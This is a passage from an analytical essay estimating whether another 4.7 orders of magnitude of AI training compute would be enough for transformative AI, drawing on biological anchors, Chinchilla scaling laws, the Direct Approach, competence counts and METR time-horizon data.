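These figures are for 2020 algorithms, and Cotra assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce them. She started from the 16-month halving time measured on ImageNet, then slowed the rate because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this gave an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. At that rate, a requirement of 10^36 in 2020 falls to about 2 × 10^35 by 2026. If efficiency instead triples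 every year, as Epoch AI estimates according to the same article, it falls to about 1.4 × 10^33.

### Objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole approach because machines needn't work the way brains do. He argued that the brain's energy use or number of synapses may therefore be a poor guide to how much compute a machine needs. He also expected a change of paradigm rather than a steady improvement in algorithms, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but people could by 1920. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this critique targets assumptions Cotra's report doesn't make. Cotra didn't claim that transformative AI would copy the brain, and she left a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough.

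The reply is fair, but Carlsmith's bridge argument supports the brain figure only as enough computation to run a mind, not to train one. For training, Cotra relies on an analogy between human learning, evolution and the way networks learn. Oddly, because the brain fixes the size of the model, a discovery that networks should learn from more data per parameter raises Cotra's estimate, even if it reduces the computation needed to reach any given level of performance.

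Other critics think Cotra miscounted evolution's computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), written during a two-month mentorship project, collects these criticisms. Rerunning evolution would mean simulating the environment as well as the brains. One critic estimates that the environment would add so little computation that the total stays at 10^41, while simulating every molecule on Earth would bring it to 10^60.

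Another critic, Ege Erdil, converted the energy that Earth has received from the Sun into computation at Landauer's limit and got 10^45. (Alexander's article attributes this figure to Cotra, apparently by mistake.) Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation with the efficiency of the human body instead of the theoretical limit and got 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's number.

Erdil also raised the problem that we would see a history in which intelligence evolved even if that almost never happens, because only intelligent beings can measure how long their evolution took. Earth may have been very lucky, and a typical rerun of evolution could take up to a million times more computation.

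There are also reasons to think evolution's total is far too high. Evolution wasn't optimized to save computation, population sizes depended on food supply, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution by her estimate. If evolution were a good guide to the computation needed, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who argued for earlier dates than Cotra's, cut this anchor's weight to 3%. These objections matter little for whether half of past scaling would be enough, because six years of threefold annual algorithmic gains would only reduce 10^41 FLOP to about 10^38, still more than six OOMs above the threshold.

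A third complaint is that the range is too wide to be informative. The unadjusted lifetime and evolution figures are 17 OOMs apart, nearly twice the number of OOMs by which training compute has grown since 2012. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still values the method because he uses it to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes Cotra's forecast.

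If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, an error of one order of magnitude (OOM) in the requirement moves the forecast date by only a year. This is a good defence of the dates, but it doesn't help much in judging whether 4.7 OOMs of compute would be enough, because an error of two OOMs could easily change the answer.

### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Her main reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the economy, and such research needs a smaller model and shorter training examples than science in general. She also concluded that her report had underestimated the compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Davidson's model, which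 adds higher spending and the use of AI to develop AI, gave a median of 2043 instead of 2053 with the same distribution of compute requirements.

Alexander's 2026 review finds that Cotra was right about a lot. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and no new paradigm has displaced neural networks. Her dates look late because effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Over six years, that adds 6.2 orders of magnitude instead of 3.3. Most of the gap comes from algorithms, the part of her model that Cotra says she spent the least time on.

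This tests how fast the supply of compute grew, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the requirement was right. Alexander reports that the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025 and got AGI in 2030. Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounted for the rest. So the 2030 result doesn't show that the biological estimate was right, because Crox had largely replaced it.

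Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found by early 2026 that leading models could do many tasks that take people hours, yet AI hadn't transformed the economy. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from. The fairer test is whether any training run has used as much compute as the anchor requires. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is far above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^27, so the lifetime anchor now looks worse than it did in 2020. The same run is still less than a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's 10^31.

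### Against half of past scaling

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, one FLOP in 2026 does as much as 729 FLOP did in 2020, so the 2026 threshold of 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP is equivalent to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the central values of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together have 35% of Cotra's weight. The medium-horizon anchor, with another 30%, ranges from just below this adjusted threshold to about ten times above it. At Cotra's slower rate of 30% a year, the threshold is equivalent to only about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which exceeds just the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, with 25% of the weight.

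Davidson's median of 10^36 is 1.5 OOMs above the threshold at the faster rate and 3.7 above it at the slower one. If the biological estimate is right, half of past scaling would probably not be enough with 2026 algorithms.

But if training compute grows fivefold a year, another 4.7 OOMs take almost seven years. Over that time, algorithms that improve threefold a year add 3.2 OOMs, about twice the gap between the threshold and the median. Algorithms that improve 30% a year add less than one OOM, which is not enough to close it.

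## What do scaling laws imply about the training compute needed?

Biological anchors base the size of the system on the brain, while scaling laws are based on measurements of AI systems. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve that they can extend to models nobody has built yet. The curve only covers text prediction, so estimating the compute needed for automation also requires a way to convert prediction error into the ability to do a job.

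### Prediction error and its floor

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.86 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 16%.

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. It has the form

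L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from it having seen too little text. Both shrink as powers of N and D. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because human writing is partly unpredictable. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind built to test it.

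DeepMind's published constants fit its own data badly, because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the law. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. A model with those proportions would have 2.9 × 10^12 parameters and would read 5.8 × 10^13 tokens. The size term is then 0.022 and the data term 0.019, for a loss of 1.817 + 0.042 = 1.859. (Astra's actual design is not public, so this is only an illustration of the law.)

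More compute can remove only the 0.042 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what is left, so halving it takes about 50 times more compute. At 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, the threshold for half of past scaling, 0.006 would remain.

### From prediction error to a length of text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to judge whether 0.006 is low enough to automate a job, which Barnett calls the Direct Approach. It assumes that an AI is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from a competent human's. For example, if experts can't tell an AI's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the AI must be at least as good at writing them, since otherwise its mistakes would give it away.

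Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds and updates them after each token by comparing how likely a person and the model were to write it. The judge stops at 90% confidence. If the judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly, and the floor is the true unpredictability of human writing, the evidence per token of human text is on average equal to the excess loss, the part above the floor. The judge therefore needs about

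k = 1.76 ÷ (excess loss)

tokens. (The odds must reach 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.2. The average is 1.76 because one time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer.) Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text the judge needs, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also points out.

Real judges are worse than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a "slowdown" factor. The median guess among Epoch AI staff was 53. With the refitted law, the results are:

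| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Tokens a perfect judge needs | Tokens a judge 53 times slower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 12 | 650 |
| 10^27 | 0.042 | 42 | 2,200 |
| 4.6 × 10^31 | 0.006 | 285 | 15,000 |

How large k has to be depends on the length of the task. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell apart from another grandmaster. Almost all games end sooner, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. For science, Epoch AI used the length of an average paper, about 5,600 tokens. With the refitted scaling law and the median slowdown, a model that could fool the judge for that long would take about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP to train, well within half of past scaling.

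But the compute requirement rises steeply with length. Because the excess loss falls so slowly, a text ten times as long takes about 5.6 more OOMs of compute. Half of past scaling, 4.7 OOMs, makes the text only about seven times as long. That is easily enough if the right length is one paper, but not if it is ten.

### A bound with guesses inside it

The result is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because imitating people perfectly can be harder than doing their work. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves no human would. The judge might also recognise the model by a quirk of style that doesn't affect the quality of the work. Developers only need the work, and they may find a way to get it with less compute.

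Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing. Sempere found the approach elegant but disliked the slowdown factor, since a judge who knows they update too slowly could update faster. Real judges probably also misread some evidence as favoring the wrong side. And a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring error, which doesn't fit the assumption that evidence arrives steadily. Sempere still thought the assumptions were reasonable approximations.

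The bigger problem is that the answer depends heavily on two inputs that nobody has measured. Epoch AI polled its staff for estimates of both. The slowdown factor had a 70% interval of about 10 to 290, and the required length had an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle near 21,000. With the middle values of both, DeepMind's original constants give a requirement of about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, and the refitted ones give 3 × 10^32. Correcting a fitting error in DeepMind's study therefore lowers the requirement by more than two OOMs. Requiring the judge to be 99% confident instead of 90% lowers it by another 2.3 OOMs, because the judge then needs more text to identify the same model.

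In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, found the same sensitivity in Epoch AI's forecasting code. The refitted constants made the forecast date earlier, and seemingly plausible changes to the two polled inputs made the median decades later.

Epoch AI also adjusted for the result being an upper bound. It multiplied the number of OOMs between 10^25 FLOP and each requirement by five sevenths, which lowers 6 × 10^34 to about 10^32. The fraction is a judgement, but Epoch AI argued that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if developers kept using models of this type.

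### Barnett's distribution

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (May 2023), Barnett gave a personal estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2023 algorithms, centred around 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. Barnett counted AI as transformative if, for example, world output in one year rose to more than 30% above its previous peak. That could happen before AI can do every cognitive task people are paid for, so full automation may need more compute.

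If the estimate is a normal distribution over OOMs with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 3, then 33% of it lies below 5 × 10^30 FLOP, the top of the back-of-the-envelope range from April 2025. That threshold has a logarithm of 30.7, which is 0.43 standard deviations below the mean. For the threshold based on Astra, the share is 46%.

These shares compare a threshold set with later algorithms to a requirement stated for 2023 algorithms. Crediting the progress in between raises them:

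| Threshold (FLOP) | Algorithmic progress credited | Equivalent with 2023 algorithms (FLOP) | Share of the distribution below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^30 | none | 5 × 10^30 | 33% |
| 5 × 10^30 | 2 years at 0.4 OOMs a year | 3 × 10^31 | 43% |
| 4.6 × 10^31 | none | 4.6 × 10^31 | 46% |
| 4.6 × 10^31 | 3 years, one halving every 16 months | 2 × 10^32 | 55% |
| 4.6 × 10^31 | 3 years at 0.4 OOMs a year | 7 × 10^32 | 61% |
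| 4.6 × 10^31 | 10 years at 0.4 OOMs a year | 5 × 10^35 | 89% |

The last row assumes that developers reach the threshold in about seven years, using the algorithms of 2033. The claim is about as likely as not to be true if those future algorithms don't count, and fairly likely if they do.

The shares are slightly too high, because the distribution gave some probability to compute levels that have since proved insufficient. Astra's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, if algorithms improved by 0.4 OOMs a year, and 10% of the distribution lies below that. Removing that 10% lowers the 61% to 57%. Barnett and Besiroglu argued, when the largest run was about 10^25 FLOP, that a failure at one level should also lower the odds that slightly higher levels are enough, so the real correction is larger.

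These percentages are Barnett's judgement in 2023. He drew on the Direct Approach but chose the centre and width of the distribution himself. Moving the centre up by two OOMs, which is less than the effect of the fitting error, lowers the 61% to 35%, and moving it down by two raises it to 83%.

### How far the curve reaches

DeepMind fitted its scaling law to training runs that used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, then tested the result by training Chinchilla with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold for half of past scaling is nearly eight OOMs above Chinchilla, and the published tests cover only small parts of that range.

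One of the longest-range tests of scaling laws used Delphi, a set of models from the open research group Marin. Marin forecast the loss of runs of up to 10^23 FLOP from runs no larger than 3 × 10^20 FLOP. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while a Chinchilla law fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) found that a scaling law predicted, to within 1%, the loss of runs up to 113 times larger than those it was fitted to.

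A 1% error on a loss of 1.86 is 0.019, nearly half of the excess loss left at 10^27 FLOP. The refitted law predicts that loss will fall by only 0.036 between 10^27 and 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, about twice Delphi's average error over a far shorter extrapolation. Forecasting a larger model's loss is much easier than forecasting the compute needed to reach a particular loss, because the curve is so flat near the floor.

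*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fit them at least as well as the standard one. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by 14-fold to 146-fold. Half of past scaling would require a much longer extrapolation, to 46,000 times today's largest run.

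The formula also treats the errors from size and data as independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that increasing both together helps more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding one exponent to capture this cut the prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The best ratio of tokens to parameters differs between the two formulas by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest runs. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested DeepMind's advice on dividing compute between size and data and found it robust.

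In every published test, loss has kept falling roughly as a power law as training compute increases. This is decent evidence that another one or two orders of magnitude of compute will help, but weak evidence about how much compute a model needs to become good enough to replace a scientist.

The floor is also uncertain. It is the limit for one kind of network and one collection of text, and it is known only by extrapolating the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, almost as large as the excess above the floor at 10^27 FLOP. If human writing is more predictable than the fitted floor implies, the judge has more evidence per token than the method assumes, and the upper bound could be too low.

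### Running out of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10^16 tokens. Shared among eight billion people, that is 1.5 million tokens each, or about 130 hours of continuous talking. Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, warned in 2022 that developers had nearly used up the available text and that the world can produce only a limited amount of new text.

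The need for data grows much more slowly than the need for compute. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the two grow together, 46,000 times more compute needs only 214 times more text. Epoch AI projects that low-quality internet text will last until at least 2030, and its estimate allows for 2050. Even then, quality would still be a problem, since the web contains far more chatter than expert work.

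Developers can also train on the same text several times, though earlier studies disagreed about how much this hurts performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that covers both plentiful and scarce data. The law was fitted on models of up to 60 million parameters, and it predicted larger models about as well as it fitted the small ones. But the model in the worked example above is roughly 50,000 times larger than 60 million parameters. Video and model-written text could add to the supply, though nobody has shown that they can replace 1.2 × 10^16 tokens of human writing.

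Barnett thinks a lack of data is more likely to slow progress on particular tasks than on AI in general. Large language models do well on many language tasks with little extra training on each, so more compute can substitute for more data specific to those tasks, though this might not be true for robots.

### Low error and competent work

The loss is an average over all the text in the training mix, and most of that text is irrelevant to any given job. The loss could fall because a model gets better at predicting football reports, even if it gets no better at chemistry. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models and found uneven gains. As compute grew, performance on different academic subjects converged, but performance on regional varieties of English shifted depending on how many people speak them.

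Predicting a test score is also harder than predicting loss, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) acknowledges. In the documentation for its Delphi models, Marin Community (2026) notes that below about 10^21 FLOP, scores on hard tests stay near chance even while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. The scores would show no progress until a model suddenly began to pass. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get around this by giving small models part of the solution, fitting a curve to their scores, and extrapolating to large models that get no hints.

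Epoch AI replies that jobs combine many skills, so jumps in narrow skills should average out. It cites a 2023 study in which average scores on broad collections of test questions rose smoothly with scale. That supports forecasting test scores, but it doesn't show that a good average is enough for a job, where one weak skill can undermine the others.

Long tasks require higher reliability at each step. Barak points out that a model that is right 95% of the time is excellent at answering single questions but may go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If each step succeeds independently, the model completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, compared with 82% at 99% reliability per step. Under a power law, going from 95% to 99% takes much more compute.

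The Direct Approach has a partial answer, since the judge would eventually detect a model that went wrong. But the judge only sees the text. A scientific paper of 5,600 tokens may come from a year of failed experiments, changed plans and arguments with colleagues, almost none of which appears in it. If automating science means doing that whole year of work, the relevant length might be 10 or 100 times that of the paper, which adds 5.6 or 11 OOMs. The choice of length seems to me the weakest part of the method, because it determines the answer and came from a poll of staff.

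### Reinforcement learning follows other curves

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which uses a growing share of compute, rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing. A model can therefore become competent while remaining easy to tell from a human, which strengthens the case for treating the Direct Approach as an upper bound. The loss on human text also no longer reflects everything the model has learned.

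The gains from reinforcement learning don't follow a power law towards a floor. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how the share of problems solved grows with compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

share solved = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^b)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, a run with 10 × M of compute gets 91% of the possible gain, and a run with ten times more gets 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted its results up to 100,000 chip-hours.

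The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Some methods that looked better at small scale had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose a method from small-scale tests could end up with the worse one in a large run.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most runs stop long before they reach a ceiling, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. In two video-game environments, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of runs up to two OOMs larger, which is still far short of 4.7 OOMs.

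If the ceilings are real, extra reinforcement learning can't make up for a model that is too small. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a substantially higher ceiling than a smaller one. A developer who hits the ceiling would have to improve the method or pretrain a bigger model, and the compute needed for a bigger model still depends on the pretraining scaling law.

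## What has each tenfold increase in compute bought so far?

AI's track record can also be used to estimate how much compute full automation requires. You list the major abilities AI has gained since 2012, divide the growth in compute by their number, and estimate how many abilities are still missing. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, in *AGI is still 30 years away*.

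### Three competences in nine or ten OOMs

Besiroglu counted about three big gains in AI abilities. Programs learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then to use language fluently, and then to do abstract reasoning, coding and mathematics. Training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) over the whole period, or roughly three per gain. Besiroglu suggested three more abilities that remote work might need: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does. At the same rate, those would take about nine more OOMs, far more than the three or four that Besiroglu thought the economy could still supply.

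Half of past scaling is 4.7 orders of magnitude, which at this rate adds about one and a half competences. That is enough if AI lacks one, has about even odds of being enough if it lacks two, and is probably too little if it lacks three. More generally, half as much scaling adds half as many competences, so half of past scaling would be enough only if AI already has at least two thirds of the competences it needs. This holds however finely you divide competences, as long as you divide past and future ones the same way.

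If competences arrive at random, on average one every 3.1 OOMs, then 4.7 OOMs have a 78% chance of bringing at least one, a 44% chance of at least two and a 19% chance of at least three. Even these odds are too precise, because a rate estimated from three events is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the expected number of competences from half of past scaling could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4.

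Erdil and Barnett discussed the same question in a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, first measured progress in years. AI had made its breakthroughs in games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s, so if only three or four domains remained, full automation might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that those three domains had taken nine orders of magnitude of compute, and that compute couldn't keep growing at that pace beyond about 2030. Barnett conceded the point. Erdil expected a breakthrough in one more domain before 2030, and guessed that it wouldn't be autonomous action.

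Erdil doesn't rely much on the count, though. He gave a 20–25% chance, assuming the compute-centric view is right, that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade with about 10^30 FLOP. His overall probability was about 15%. For the rest, he uses how much computation evolution might have needed, because he sees no trend in the missing abilities to extrapolate.

### Is there anything regular to extrapolate?

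The three gains didn't come at even intervals. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used 5.3 OOMs more compute than AlexNet. GPT-3, which wrote fluent text a year later, used only half an OOM more than AlphaStar. GPT-4 used 1.8 OOMs more than GPT-3, and OpenAI's first reasoning models needed only about 1% more training compute than the models they started from. The average of "one every three" OOMs matches none of the intervals between these markers. The list also leaves out image recognition, which made AlexNet famous. Adding it makes four competences, and half of past scaling then yields two.

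Patel suggested that if 1% more compute was enough to turn a language model into a reasoning model, autonomy might take just as little. On this view, today's models are already general but hobbled, because developers give them only a few minutes' worth of context and no practice with ordinary office software. Besiroglu answered that reasoning took so little extra compute only because earlier advances were already in place. In 2015 it would have required training on tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and much faster ways of running models. Someone could have called AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, a hobbled general intelligence too. Erdil added that it didn't work very well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics.

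Both may be right. Reasoning could require a large base model even if the last step takes almost no compute. In that case, the orders of magnitude of compute between two abilities are little help in predicting how much the next one will need. Today's largest models might already be large enough, or the next ability might need a base model that nobody can afford.

The number of abilities still missing is even harder to count. Erdil argues that people notice a missing ability only when AI has become good enough at everything else for it to matter. His example, from early 2025, was a puzzle with 16 numbered files, one of which holds a password. The model pays a dollar to open a file, and it knows that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. The task is too short for models to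 fail by losing track of it, so Erdil concluded that common sense and long-range coherence are separate abilities. Barnett thought Erdil was too pessimistic, because whenever people propose a benchmark to test what models can't do, models seem to master it within a year or two.

There is some reason to expect the remaining abilities to be harder to automate than the earlier ones. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed about five OOMs of compute and better software to go from a middling club player to world champion. People's brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution probably never optimised people for chess. It has probably optimised people much more for abilities that nearly everybody has, such as handling objects or carrying out an everyday plan, and matching those may take more compute. This tendency has exceptions, but it is a reason not to assume that each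 future ability will need the same amount of compute as a past one.

### Which of the missing abilities have arrived?

Some of the gaps in AI's abilities in April 2025 have narrowed a great deal. Patel asked then about AI that uses a computer the way an office worker does, and Erdil expected it to be able to book a flight by the end of that year. GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. According to OpenAI, it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

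Besiroglu had also said he would change his mind if a model could download a game released after its training, with no guides to it on the internet, and play it to the end. At the time, Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get out of a cave in Pokémon Red but wandered around in it for two or three days. By September 2026, Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, according to a report at the launch by Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. This result fits the intent of Besiroglu's test more than its exact terms, because small puzzle games are much shorter than commercial games.

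All this took little extra compute in the largest runs. Astra used less than half an OOM more than Grok 3, the largest known model when Besiroglu and Erdil spoke. At one competence per three OOMs, that increase should have produced about 0.15 of a new competence. If you count computer use as a new competence, the rate per OOM since April 2025 has been at least six times higher.

But the list of missing abilities has grown too, much as Erdil expected. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the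 other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Few people in April 2025 named judgement as the obstacle, because models failed for simpler reasons before their judgement was tested.

### Task length per OOM

METR's time horizon measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, rather than by counting its competences. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks take humans longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon in 2023 at about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts Astra's at about a human work week.

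A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted these horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute went with tasks about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long when only four GPT models were counted. The first fit accounts for only 73% of the variation, and the post found that task length follows release date more closely than it follows compute.

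The title includes "kind of" because newer models also have better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. As a rough correction, if compute grew fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) while algorithms added 0.4 OOMs, each OOM of physical compute came with about 0.6 OOMs of algorithmic progress. The fivefold gain per OOM of physical compute then took nearly 1.6 OOMs of effective compute, or 2.8-fold per effective OOM.

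Starting from a work week and counting 50 such weeks to a year, half of past scaling would give these results:

| Basis | Gain in task length per OOM | Gain over 4.7 OOMs | Resulting task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 4.9-fold | 1,700-fold | 34 working years |
| Four GPT models | 3.2-fold | 240-fold | 5 working years |
| All models, corrected for algorithms | 2.8-fold | 115-fold | 2 working years |

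Even two years is longer than most work assignments. However, the fits badly underpredict more recent progress. Astra used about 48 times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 1.7 OOMs, so the slopes of 3.2 and 4.9 predict tasks 7 to 15 times as long. Task length actually grew 600-fold, from four minutes to about 40 hours. On a logarithmic scale, compute and the algorithmic progress that used to come with it explain 31% to 42% of the improvement.

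Other data point the same way. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, found horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Threefold a year almost exactly matches the old rate of 4.9-fold per OOM of compute, with compute growing 0.7 OOMs (fivefold) a year. If compute were still the cause and still growing that fast, tenfold a year would mean 27-fold per OOM. Growth in the largest known runs has, if anything, slowed.

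The estimates of long horizons are uncertain. According to Lee, METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tasks included few that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. Even if the estimate of Astra's horizon is off by a factor of three, the gain since GPT-4 would be at least 200-fold, so the mismatch with compute would remain.

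### Standard deviations per OOM

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt measures AI progress against the spread of ability among people. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a developer run three times as many copies of a model, each 1.25 times as fast, and also raises the model's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs), measured by the spread among people in a given profession. In a field of two million, the best person is about five SDs above the median.

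Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from exams. GPT-4, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, beat it by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the law school test. Three successive reasoning models from OpenAI gained about one SD each on competitive programming, and OpenAI has said that one of those steps used ten times more compute. The link between brain size and intelligence in people suggests a higher rate of 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt also describes progress by rank, with each OOM moving a model up 20-fold, for example from the 2,000th best engineer to the 100th, and thinks this fits better near the top of the human range.

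Taken at face value, Greenblatt's estimate implies that 4.7 OOMs would add 5.6 SDs, along with about 170 times as many copies running nearly three times as fast. A model that was a median professional in 2026 would end up better than anyone in the field. But Greenblatt meant the estimate to describe progress after AI matches the best human researchers, when it has every skill the job needs to some degree. A model that produces only useless evaluation designs is below the human scale for that task, so you can't add SDs to its position. Exams also measure what models learn most easily. For an ability like judgement, we would need to know how many OOMs it takes to reach the bottom of the human range, which Greenblatt's method can't estimate.

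### The poor exchange rate of reinforcement learning

The gain from each OOM of compute depends on how developers use it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. In later charts for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain.

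Epoch AI has estimated that 1,000 times more inference is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining. Together, these rates mean that a gain that takes two OOMs of pretraining would take three of inference or six of reinforcement learning. Half of past scaling is 4.7 OOMs, which would be worth about 1.6 OOMs of pretraining if developers spent all the extra compute on reinforcement learning. Each link in this chain is a rough estimate, and the second is based on one mathematics test.

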